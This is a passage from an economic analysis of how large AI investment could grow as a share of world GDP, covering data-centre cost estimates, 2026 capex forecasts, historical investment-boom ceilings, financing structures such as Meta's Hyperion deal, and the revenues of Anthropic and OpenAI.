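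The total depends heavily on how much construction is planned. Van Nieuwerburgh's draft of March 2026 used the same cost per gigawatt but only 200 GW of new capacity, based on announced and planned projects. That came to $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP a year, assuming nominal growth of 5 percent. The September total was a quarter higher. It is also uncertain how much of the announced capacity developers will build. If they left a third of the capacity unbuilt and spending fell in proportion, the September average would drop to 2.4 percent.

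Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt range from well below $41 billion to almost twice as much:

| Source of the cost estimate | Cost per GW | Average share of US GDP, 2025 to 2032, with the same construction |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, for a data centre that runs finished models | $25 billion to $30 billion | 2.2% to 2.7% |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | $36 billion | 3.2% |
| Epoch AI | $38 billion | 3.4% |
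| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41 billion | 3.63% |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | $60 billion to $80 billion | 5.3% to 7.1% |

S&P Global (2026) gives the lowest figures. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* reports figures from Bernstein and from Huang, whose company sells most of the processors and whose numbers are higher than most. The Daily Star also cites a count, based on public statements, of about 110 GW in planning, little more than a third of Van Nieuwerburgh's 301 GW.

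The method gives a plausible answer for 2026. Goldman Sachs counts 2.2 GW of American data centre capacity added in the first quarter and projects another 11.5 GW by the end of the year. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the total would cost about $560 billion, close to Goldman's separate estimate of $581 billion for American AI investment. The match is partly luck, because companies pay for much of a site before it opens. But completing 183 GW by 2032 would require at least 25 GW a year from 2027, nearly double the 2026 pace, so the estimate is more useful as a measure of what developers say they want to build than as a forecast of spending.

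### How far the forecasts moved in 2026

In December 2025 analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend $527 billion in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Goldman warned that this figure might be as much as $200 billion too low. By August 2026 the consensus had risen by about half, to $794 billion, which was more than even Goldman had allowed for. Analysts had also underestimated spending in both previous years, initially forecasting growth of roughly 20 percent when actual growth exceeded 50 percent.

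TrendForce revised its forecasts just as often. Its *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) implied that capital spending by eight cloud companies would grow about 24 percent in 2026. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) explains that the firm later raised its growth forecast to 61 percent and then, in May, after adding ByteDance, to 79 percent, for a total of $830 billion. TrendForce raised the growth forecast again to 98 percent in August and 106 percent in October. Between May and October, its forecast of 2026 spending by the same nine companies rose by 15 percent.

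The combined spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have recently stopped rising. Fitzgerald's table of their guidance shows a total of about $640 billion in January, $720 billion to $745 billion in July and $720 billion to $740 billion at the end of October. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its plan from $175 billion to $170 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed the cut on late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

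None of the four has given a total for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Analysts have also raised their forecasts for 2027. Their consensus for the hyperscalers was $920 billion in June, according to the Danish business weekly Økonomisk Ugebrev. By November it was $1.04 trillion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone, according to a report by the investment bank Jefferies, summarised in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Morgan Stanley expects eight companies to spend $1.64 trillion in 2027 and $1.76 trillion in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion*. But Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause.

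### Higher prices also raise the share

Some of the growth in spending covers higher component prices and adds no computing power. In May, TrendForce attributed roughly $25 billion of the $190 billion in capex that Microsoft was then planning to rising component costs. Memory has become especially expensive. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for server memory will rise by about 270 percent during 2026, and estimates that memory will account for 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

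The estimate for next year is hard to believe. Google said that servers and networking made up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and data centres made up the rest. If other companies divide their budgets similarly, memory at 68 percent would leave no hardware money for processors. But TrendForce's server forecasts also imply higher prices. EconoTimes reports that the firm expects revenue from AI servers to grow more than 90 percent in 2027 and shipments only about 36 percent, which would raise the average price of a server by about 40 percent. Part of that increase would reflect more powerful machines, and part would reflect shortages.

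When shortages raise prices, the spending share s rises and price-performance p falls. A forecaster who uses TrendForce's figure for next year's spending growth and assumes that price-performance keeps improving 1.49x a year may therefore overestimate compute growth.

### Starting values for the projection

The projection starts from Goldman's world share, because it covers the whole industry, tries to isolate AI, and compares world investment with world output.

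| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment as a share of world GDP, 2026 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Growth factor of that share, per year | 1.25x | 1.5x | 1.75x |

The low share is based on Goldman Sachs Global Institute's figure of $765 billion. The high share is based on the sum of TrendForce's $957 billion and the roughly $365 billion that Goldman attributes to companies other than the American hyperscalers. That sum is probably too large, because it counts some Chinese companies twice and includes capex that isn't for AI.

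The growth factor depends on how much faster AI investment grows than nominal GDP. The 60 percent growth that TrendForce forecasts for 2027 would raise the share about 1.5x if world output grows 5 or 6 percent in dollars. Goldman forecasts a similar increase, from 0.9 to 1.3 percent. The low value is the average yearly growth in Goldman's forecast to 2028, which includes the expected slowdown after 2027. The high value assumes the same growth as in 2026, when hyperscaler capex grew 87 percent on Vanguard's figures and world output grew almost 7 percent in dollars.

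Using 1.5x beyond 2027 assumes that analysts are again predicting a slowdown too early. They have done so three years in a row, but AI investment was a much smaller share of world GDP then. The range also leaves out the possibility that Wood is right. If he is, the share would stop rising at around 1 percent, and investors would halt the growth in spending long before the size of the economy limited it.

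## Setting a ceiling on AI's share of the economy

AI investment will pass 1 percent of world GDP in 2027 if current forecasts are right, and a projection needs a ceiling on that share. A forecaster can base the ceiling on what economies spent on earlier building booms, what governments spent on urgent projects, how much the world saves, or how much AI would have to produce to pay for its own equipment. The estimates range from below 1 percent to about 15 percent, partly because some cover a single project and others a whole industry or war effort.

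### Past investment booms

The best historical figures are for the United States. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft gives averages for four building booms, and Slok gives peaks for telecoms and housing.

| American boom | Average share of US GDP | Peak share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1865 to 1890 | 2.4% | |
| Electrification, 1905 to 1925 | 1.1% | |
| Interstate highways, 1956 to 1973 | 1.6% | |
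| Telecoms and fibre, 1996 to 2003 | 0.8% | 1.2% (2000) |
| Housing | | 6.6% (2005) |

Peaks in spending can be much higher than twenty-year averages. The investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts peak railway spending at 6 percent of GDP, two and a half times the long-run average. Goldman Sachs puts the peaks of earlier general-purpose technologies at 2 to 5 percent. Estimates also depend on definitions. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the telecoms peak at about 1.5 percent, a quarter higher than Slok's estimate.

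These are shares of one country's GDP and have to be converted to shares of world GDP. According to Goldman's figures, about 58 percent of AI investment is in the United States. If that fraction holds and AI investment in the United States reaches 6.6 percent of American GDP, as housing investment did at its peak, AI investment worldwide would be about 2.9 percent of world GDP.

A peak share of GDP is also a poor guide to what an economy can sustain. Housing investment fell from 6.2 percent of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0 percent at the end of 2008, and Slok blames this fall for the severity of the recession. Telecoms investment had risen by only 0.4 percentage points, and its collapse brought on the mildest recession since the war. Under the consensus forecast, hyperscaler capex rises by about 0.85 percentage points of American GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 for housing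 at its fastest. AI's share could therefore rise above a sustainable level and then fall. But housing also suggests that the ceiling is fairly high, because it took about 4.4 percent of GDP in the mid-1990s, before its boom began.

AI chips don't last for decades, as railways and houses do. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25 percent of its value a year, against 7 percent for other capital. If AI investment held a constant share of an economy growing 3 percent a year, the AI capital stock would also grow 3 percent a year. Annual investment would then equal 28 percent of the stock, and about nine tenths of it would go on replacement. Railway companies could stop investing once they had laid their tracks, but AI companies would have to keep spending close to the ceiling to maintain their capital stock. This is a reason to set the ceiling below the historical peaks.

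### State projects and the early forecasts

Governments have sometimes spent heavily on projects without expecting a financial return, and several early AI forecasters used such projects to set limits on the cost of a single training run.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) assumed that the American government would spend at most 1 percent of GDP, then $200 billion, on one AI experiment, and that a private company would spend at most $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Carey started from an experiment costing $10 million and calculated that costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, companies would reach their limit in about four years and the government in five or six. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so the trend could last a decade at most.

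The 1 percent figure came from the Manhattan Project, but the source Carey quotes compares the project's entire three-year cost with one year's GDP. The project therefore cost an average of about a third of a percent of GDP a year. NASA's whole budget peaked in 1966 at $4.5 billion, or 0.55 percent of GDP.

Carey's limits were never tested. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a Congressional committee that he expected the trend in compute to continue for another five years, but according to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), the trend ended around May 2018, when OpenAI published it.

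Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most influential forecast of this kind in 2020, estimating when a developer could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. Hadshar quotes her assumptions in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. Its cost would eventually reach about 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, and then grow with that country's economy, at 3 percent a year.

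Cotra based the 1 percent on the Manhattan Project, which cost a total of 1.7 percent of a year's GDP over five years, and Apollo, which cost 3.6 percent over four. She based the $100 billion on the finances of the largest technology companies, which each held $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow 10 to 50 percent of a market value near $1 trillion. That would pay for a project of several hundred billion dollars by 2040, and she guessed that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as its final run. OpenAI spends about ten times as much on research compute as on final runs, which is at the top of that range.

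Cotra's forecast for 2025 was about twice the actual cost, since training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Forecasters with good track records did worse in a 2022 tournament, two years after her forecast. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which Hadshar found was already too low in 2023. They also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after that, while Cotra had assumed every 2.5 years.

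Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared both forecasts with Epoch AI's data, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra and Davidson had come close on growth in spending and on the price of computing. They were far off on algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30 percent a year but which improved by about 200 percent. Their accuracy on spending growth is no evidence for Cotra's cap, because spending is still far below it. One percent of American GDP is now about $320 billion, some 650 times the cost of Grok 4.

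Lohn and Musser didn't set a cap in 2022, but they compared the cost of a training run with two scientific projects, as well as with Apollo and American GDP. On the old trend, a run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, by October 2022, and as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. There were signs that the trend had already broken. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. Their figure for Apollo, 2.2 percent of GDP a year, can't be right if all of NASA's spending peaked at 0.55 percent. With the correct figure, a run would overtake Apollo only about seven months earlier, because costs on that trend quadruple in that time.

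A cap on the cost of one training run is a poor guide to a ceiling on total AI investment. If AI investment reached 5 percent of world GDP, or $6.3 trillion at 2026 output, a run at Cotra's cap of $320 billion would take 5 percent of that investment. Grok 4 cost about 0.05 percent of one year's AI investment at the 2026 level. Reaching the cap in this scenario would therefore require a hundredfold rise in the share spent on a single run and a sixfold rise in total investment.

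Military spending is a better comparison for a whole industry. Carey cites figures that put US defence spending at 15 percent of GDP in 1952, during the Korean War, and nuclear weapons at an average of 30 percent of the defence budget from 1947 to 1952. Multiplying the two gives 4.5 percent of GDP for nuclear weapons in 1952, though the share was probably lower in the earlier years, when the defence budget was smaller. A rich country can spend this much when its government raises taxes and decides where the money goes. These levels are a plausible guide to AI spending only if governments come to treat AI as a matter of national survival, and many would have to do so at once for AI's share of the world economy to approach 15 percent.

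### Competing for the world's savings

About 27 percent of world output goes to investment of all kinds, according to IMF figures used by Martens (2024) in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*. Since the world can't borrow from outside, its investment has to equal its saving. If AI's share of output rises, people must consume less or other investment must shrink.

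Suppose total investment stays at 27 percent of output. AI investment now takes 0.9 points of that, and everything else takes 26.1. If AI investment rose to 3 percent of output, other investment would have to fall by 8 percent relative to output. At 5 percent it would have to fall by 16 percent, and at 10 percent by more than a third, leaving much less for homes, factories and roads. If consumers and governments gave up the money instead, a 10 percent AI share would cut their spending by about an eighth relative to output. Faster growth would make either cut easier, because other spending could still rise in absolute terms while its share fell.

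The shift is furthest along in the United States. Wachter and Wachter put the capex of five hyperscalers at 3.3 percent of US private fixed investment in 2022, 13.7 percent in 2026 and 19.2 percent in 2027. These percentages are somewhat too high because they include the companies' investment abroad.

One kind of investment usually displaces another by pushing up interest rates, but higher rates would slow AI investment less than most other investment. Equipment must earn the return investors require plus the value it loses each year. Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15 percent for AI capital and 5 percent for other capital. With depreciation included, a dollar of AI capital must earn 40 cents a year and a dollar of other capital 12 cents. If rates rise by two percentage points, the yearly cost of AI capital goes up by 5 percent and that of other capital by 17 percent, so homebuilders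 and manufacturers would cut back well before the hyperscalers did.

Wachter and Wachter estimate a small effect on rates. With moderate risk aversion, the safe interest rate rises by 0.2 percentage points in their mildest scenario and by a little over 0.5 in their most extreme. It rises in their model because people who expect to be richer save less today. When they calculate investment, however, they assume that global investors will supply any amount of capital at the required return. This assumption is reasonable for one country's AI companies at today's scale, but much less so for an industry that takes 5 or 10 percent of world output. At that scale, the pressure on rates would probably be stronger than they estimate.

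Shortages would also raise prices, as they have for memory in 2026, so part of the money would buy no extra computing capacity.

The savings approach sets no definite ceiling. It is mainly useful for showing that world saving could easily finance an AI share of 3 percent, and that a share of 10 percent would change what the rest of the economy can build.

### The share that AI's output would justify

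In the long run AI companies can keep replacing their equipment only if AI earns enough to pay for it. Wachter and Wachter's model makes it possible to calculate how much that is. Let Y_A be the AI sector's yearly output, K its capital, α the fraction of its income that goes to the owners of capital, r the required return and δ the depreciation rate. Companies add capital until the last dollar of it just earns its yearly cost, so that

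αY_A = (r + δ)K.

Keeping the capital stock constant takes investment of I = δK. Substituting for K gives

I / Y_A = αδ / (r + δ).

With their values of one third for α, 0.15 for r and 0.25 for δ, the ratio is 0.21, so AI investment can settle at about a fifth of AI's own output. For that investment to settle at a ceiling of 5 percent of GDP, the AI sector must produce 24 percent of GDP.

The three scenarios for after 2030 follow this rule closely. They differ in how many further jumps in AI productivity occur in 2029 and 2030.

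| Further productivity jumps | Assumed probability | AI's share of output | Gain in GDP from AI | Yearly AI investment | As a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $0.4 trillion | 1.7% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1.2 trillion | 4.1% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3.2 trillion | 8.4% |

The last column follows from the model's GDP, which starts at about $24 trillion. The size of each jump is less certain than the rule. Wachter and Wachter infer it from investment, by calculating how much more productive AI must have become for the companies' spending through 2027 to break even. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the companies may be too optimistic, or that each may be building for a market that only one of them can win. In either case, the true gain is smaller.

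The rule is most sensitive to α. An AI company that needs few workers might pay 60 percent of its income to the owners of its equipment, which would make the ratio 0.375. An AI sector producing 13 percent of GDP could then sustain investment of 5 percent of GDP.

The ceiling also depends on how much of AI's value AI companies can charge for. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how cheap electricity let American manufacturers reorganise their factories, while the utilities sold power at regulated rates and kept little of the gain. Railways faced similar constraints. If competition or regulation also limits what AI companies can charge, AI could transform the economy and still support only a modest share of investment.

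AI's measured output is still very small. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* quotes an estimate of about $250 billion for 2025, which is less than 1 percent of American output and about 0.2 percent of the world's. By the one-fifth rule, sustaining $1 trillion of investment a year would take nearly twenty times that output, so present spending depends on the sector growing much larger.

### Does a fast-improving sector take a larger share?

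A sector's technology can improve rapidly without the sector growing as a share of the economy, because progress also makes its product cheaper. Martens addresses this using a 2021 analysis by the economist William Nordhaus, which divides the economy into a fast-improving sector and a slow one.

Let σ be the percentage by which purchases of the fast sector's product rise, relative to other purchases, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. If its relative price falls at a rate d each year, the ratio of spending on the fast sector to spending on the slow one grows at

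(σ − 1) × d.

When σ is below 1, buyers don't increase their purchases enough to offset the lower price, so the fast sector's share of the economy shrinks and overall growth slows. The economist William Baumol called this cost disease. When σ is above 1, the fast sector's share grows and overall growth speeds up, but the shift can be slow. If σ is 1.2 and the relative price falls at 30 percent a year, the spending ratio grows 6 percent a year, and a sector takes forty years to grow from 1 percent of the economy to 10 percent.

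Nordhaus found no clear evidence that falling prices for phones, computers and telecoms had changed their share of GDP, which suggests a σ near 1. He also looked at the supply side, where growth can accelerate if information capital becomes an ever larger share of all capital. Martens repeats Nordhaus's name for this case, "growth euphoria". American data showed this share rising, but so slowly that any acceleration was at least a century away.

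His data predate generative AI, and AI capital is now growing far faster than the capital he measured. But the estimate that Import AI quotes is similar to his finding. In that estimate, quality-adjusted AI output grows about 2,600 percent a year, while revenue grows only moderately because the price of any given capability falls almost as fast. AI could be an exception if it keeps taking over new kinds of work, since each new use adds buyers who had no reason to pay for the earlier versions.

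To compare costs with benefits, Martens assumes that training costs keep growing about 2.4x to 2.6x a year, that computing infrastructure costs ten times as much as training a model, and that five companies each build their own infrastructure. The total is $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion, or 160 percent of world GDP, in 2035. He gives the 2030 figure as 7 percent of GDP, but $2.5 trillion is 7 percent of the $36 trillion he expects the world to *invest* that year and only 1.7 percent of his GDP figure of $143 trillion. The 2035 total is still impossible, but the corrected 2030 share looks affordable and is not far above Goldman's forecast of 1.4 percent for 2028.

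Martens's break-even calculation supposes that AI companies invest $1 trillion and thereby raise productivity by 3 percent in the other 90 percent of the economy, which increases GDP by 2.7 percent. If the companies capture the whole gain, they need an economy of $37 trillion to recover their money. If they capture half, they need one about twice as large, roughly the combined GDP of all advanced economies. Martens concludes that $1 trillion is a plausible choke point, and that investment can exceed it only by raising productivity even faster.

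This test is too strict because it requires the companies to recover their full investment from a single year's gain. At Wachter and Wachter's yearly cost of 40 cents per dollar of capital, $1 trillion of AI capital has to earn $400 billion a year. Companies that capture half the gain would need AI to add $800 billion to output, or 1.1 percent of the advanced economies' GDP. Investment has reached $1 trillion a year without stalling, though it is too early to say whether it has paid off.

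Martens expects something between an AI winter, in which investment freezes, and a growth explosion. He thinks acceleration is unlikely unless AI learns to automate automation itself. He also warns that companies afraid of missing out and countries afraid of falling behind may invest more than the returns justify, so the ceiling could temporarily be higher than expected profits would support.

### Three ceilings

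The projection uses ceilings of 3, 5 and 10 percent of world GDP. The table shows what each would amount to at 2026 levels of output. Its American column assumes that 58 percent of AI investment stays in the United States, and its last column uses the one-fifth rule.

| Ceiling | AI investment per year | Share of all world investment | AI investment in the US, as a share of US GDP | AI's share of output needed to sustain it |
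|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.8 trillion | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| 5% | $6.3 trillion | 19% | 11% | 24% |
| 10% | $12.6 trillion | 37% | 23% | 48% |

At a ceiling of **3 percent**, AI becomes one of the world's largest industries, but the economy otherwise works much as it does now. American AI investment slightly exceeds the peak of the housing boom and stays there, which no earlier technology boom did. History supports this ceiling best. It is still more than three times the present share, and it would be too high if AI companies end up like the electric utilities.

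**At a ceiling of 5 percent**, the whole world spends as large a share of its GDP on AI as the most intense technology booms took from single countries at their peaks. AI does a large part of the work now done in offices, and its owners earn enough from this to replace their chips every few years. Much more of the building takes place outside the United States, because 11 percent of American GDP would be almost two thirds of the country's present private investment. Van Nieuwerburgh projects an American build-out averaging 3.63 percent of GDP, which he finds is a larger share than the canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecoms booms took. A middle ceiling of 5 percent is therefore already generous.

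If AI investment reached 10 percent of world output, either AI would be producing something like half of that output, or governments would be racing each other and no longer requiring a return. In the first case, the economy would almost certainly be growing much faster than 3 percent a year, so a forecaster who combines a 10 percent ceiling with ordinary growth is in effect assuming a government race. American AI investment would exceed all current private investment in the United States unless other countries built most of the new capacity.

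## Checking whether revenue and finance can carry the spending

AI investment could stall well below 3 percent of world GDP, because companies have to pay for chips and data centres years before they know what customers will pay. The largest buyers have covered most of the cost from the profits of their other businesses, but those profits are no longer enough. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will for the first time exceed their operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses bring in before they invest.

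Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, reports that the rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects these five companies and SpaceX to spend more than they bring in during 2026 and 2027, and to recover no earlier than 2029. In its models, the agency generally assumes that revenue will accelerate and capex growth will slow in 2028. If spending instead kept growing 60 percent a year after 2028, revenue would have to grow much faster than the agency assumes, or lenders and shareholders would have to cover much larger deficits.

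### Borrowing and renting

Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion the hyperscalers need for additional compute from 2025 to 2028. About 40 percent of the total would be debt, including roughly $800 billion from private credit funds. He describes several ways of raising the money, which differ in who loses if demand falls short.

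| Method | Where the money comes from | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leases | Another company builds and owns the data centre, and a hyperscaler rents it | The owner depends on one tenant, and the tenant owes rent for years |
| Joint ventures | A partner buys part of the project, often through a company created for the purpose | The debt can stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, but guarantees can bring losses back to it |
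| Project debt | Lenders rely on the income from a single site | Debt is often 70 to 80 percent of the site's value, so a modest fall in value can ruin the owners |
| Private credit | Investment funds lend directly to the project | Outsiders find it harder to see who would bear a loss |
| Securitisation | Financial firms package claims on data centre income and sell them | More investors share any loss, but lenders who plan to sell a loan may check it less carefully |
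| Debt backed by chips | Lenders can take the chips if the borrower fails to pay | Chips lose value quickly, so lenders may recover little |

Meta's Hyperion data centre combines several of these methods. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, or 90 percent of the project's $30 billion value. Meta will rent the site under five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049, and can leave at each renewal. If it leaves, the owners sell the property it gives up, and Meta pays the difference if the sale brings in less than a guaranteed price.

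Meta is therefore certain to owe either more rent or the guarantee, yet accounting rules let it keep both off its balance sheet for now. It pays for this through higher rent, because the joint venture's debt yields 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. This difference adds over $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh also cites Moody's, another rating agency, which found that hyperscalers have about $970 billion in lease commitments, $660 billion of which is not on their balance sheets.

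With so much debt, a 10 percent fall in the project's value would wipe out its owners' stake. 许's *史上最大投资潮* puts the project's income at about 1.15 times its debt payments, so if income fell by more than 13 percent, it would no longer cover them. Meta's guarantee protects the lenders, which makes the debt about as safe as Meta itself. In the Brookings podcast *The $10 trillion question* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that companies had issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through such structures and that banks held around half of it. He thought it was too early to call this a risk to the whole financial system.

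Outside finance has so far gone mainly into buildings. Hyperion will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity, so its $30 billion in financing comes to $15 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that buildings and power alone cost $13 billion per gigawatt, which suggests the financing pays for little or no equipment. Equipment makes up about two thirds of the total cost, and hyperscalers still buy much of it with their own money.

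Nvidia is trying to change this with a $500 billion financing push, equal to about half of the world's AI investment in 2026. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) describes the push as a test of whether investors will treat compute as infrastructure. But lenders have good reasons to be more careful with chips than with buildings. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) revisits the warnings of Arun, an analyst of data centre finance. New bond sales have eased his worry that too many loans would fall due at once. He is still concerned that chips lose value faster than their leases run out, and that companies use expected growth as security for loans that pay for more growth.

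The different kinds of finance could also fail together. Chicago Booth gives the example of an institution that owns hyperscaler shares, a data centre fund, a private credit fund and an insurer's securities. These holdings may all depend on demand for AI, the same few borrowers and the resale value of the same kind of equipment, even though they look diversified.

### Selling shares

Selling shares suits an uncertain investment better than borrowing does, because the company owes no fixed repayments. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The $81 billion would pay for about one month of the world's AI investment at the 2026 rate. Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of itself to raise the money,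 and could raise a lot more the same way if its valuation holds.

However, investors can lose interest quickly. OpenAI cut the target for its latest private funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by November 6 it had raised only about $11 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. But a source cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) says OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last about three years at this rate if all of it is cash. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and how much it can raise will depend on whether its revenue is growing again by then.

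### How much revenue the capital needs

Suppose companies own AI capital worth K and want to keep replacing it. Their yearly revenue R has to cover the required return r and depreciation δ, as in Wachter and Wachter's model, plus running costs c:

R = K(r + δ) + c.

If K is $1 trillion, about as much as the world invested in AI in 2026, then by Van Nieuwerburgh's cost shares roughly $680 billion pays for computing equipment and $320 billion for buildings and power supply. We assume the equipment lasts five years, the rest lasts twenty, and investors require a 10 percent return. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys about 24 gigawatts of capacity.

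| Yearly cost | Calculation | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing equipment | 680 / 5 | 136 |
| Replacing buildings and power supply | 320 / 20 | 16 |
| Return to investors | 10% of 1,000 | 100 |
| Electricity | 24 gigawatts all year at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour | 15 |
| Staff, maintenance and insurance | assumed 1.5% of 1,000 | 15 |
| Revenue needed | | 282 |

Each dollar of AI capital therefore has to bring in about 28 cents a year. The revenue needed depends most on how long the equipment lasts. It rises to $373 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $243 billion if it lasts seven. With the original equipment lifetimes but Wachter and Wachter's 15 percent return, it would be $332 billion. Owners who never planned to replace anything would need only about $247 billion, because they would recover part of their money each year and need no further return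 on that part.

### What AI companies earn

The two largest independent developers publish or leak annualised revenue, which turns recent sales into a yearly rate. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. One strong month therefore raises the figure a lot. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion, compared with the $81 billion run rate.

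| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Annualised revenue since the third quarter | up about 14% in October | flat |

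Together the two companies take in about $131 billion a year. That is less than half of the $282 billion a year needed to support $1 trillion of AI capital worldwide, but the two companies use only part of that capital. If they use 30 percent, their share needs about $85 billion a year, which is less than they already take in. Their revenue also has to cover staff and other costs, though. In the third quarter they lost about $14 billion, nearly all of it at OpenAI, on revenue of $27 billion, so they would have needed about 50 percent more revenue to break even at the same costs.

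It is harder to tell whether the rest of the capital earns back its cost. Ehsan reports that cloud revenue grew 39 percent at Amazon and 103 percent at Google in the year to the third quarter. Adding these sales to the developers' revenue would count some money twice, because Anthropic buys computing from both companies. Both also own large stakes in Anthropic, and part of what they invest comes back as cloud revenue. Google and Meta also use AI in their advertising businesses, and outsiders cannot easily separate what it earns from the rest of their advertising revenue.

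The required revenue will rise quickly if investment does. If investment grew another 60 percent, it would reach $1.6 trillion in 2027, and the purchases of the two years together would need about $730 billion of revenue a year. A 30 percent share of that is $220 billion, or 1.7 times what Anthropic and OpenAI take in now. After that, the requirement would grow about 60 percent a year for as long as investment did. Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster, with quarterly revenue up twelvefold in a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue is nearly four times its 2025 revenue, which *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) gives as $13.07 billion. But OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of 2026, and its revenue has been flat for two months. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its own growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

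Anthropic's contracts leave little room for a long slowdown. The company has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. That averages $106 billion a year, nearly a third more than Anthropic's current annualised revenue.

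Anthropic's customers have committed far less money to it than it has committed to compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic told investors that it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. But its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, only about $1.35 for each dollar of the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers and the $9.7 billion it spent on research. The company may be using a narrower definition of computing costs or more recent results.

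Other companies have borrowed money relying on these promises. Anthropic itself spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). If Anthropic's growth fell short, the companies that own the data centres and their lenders would be in financial trouble too.

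### Investing in steps

Companies that can raise the money may still prefer to spend it in stages. In 2025 Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because overestimating the returns would cost them far too much. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one.

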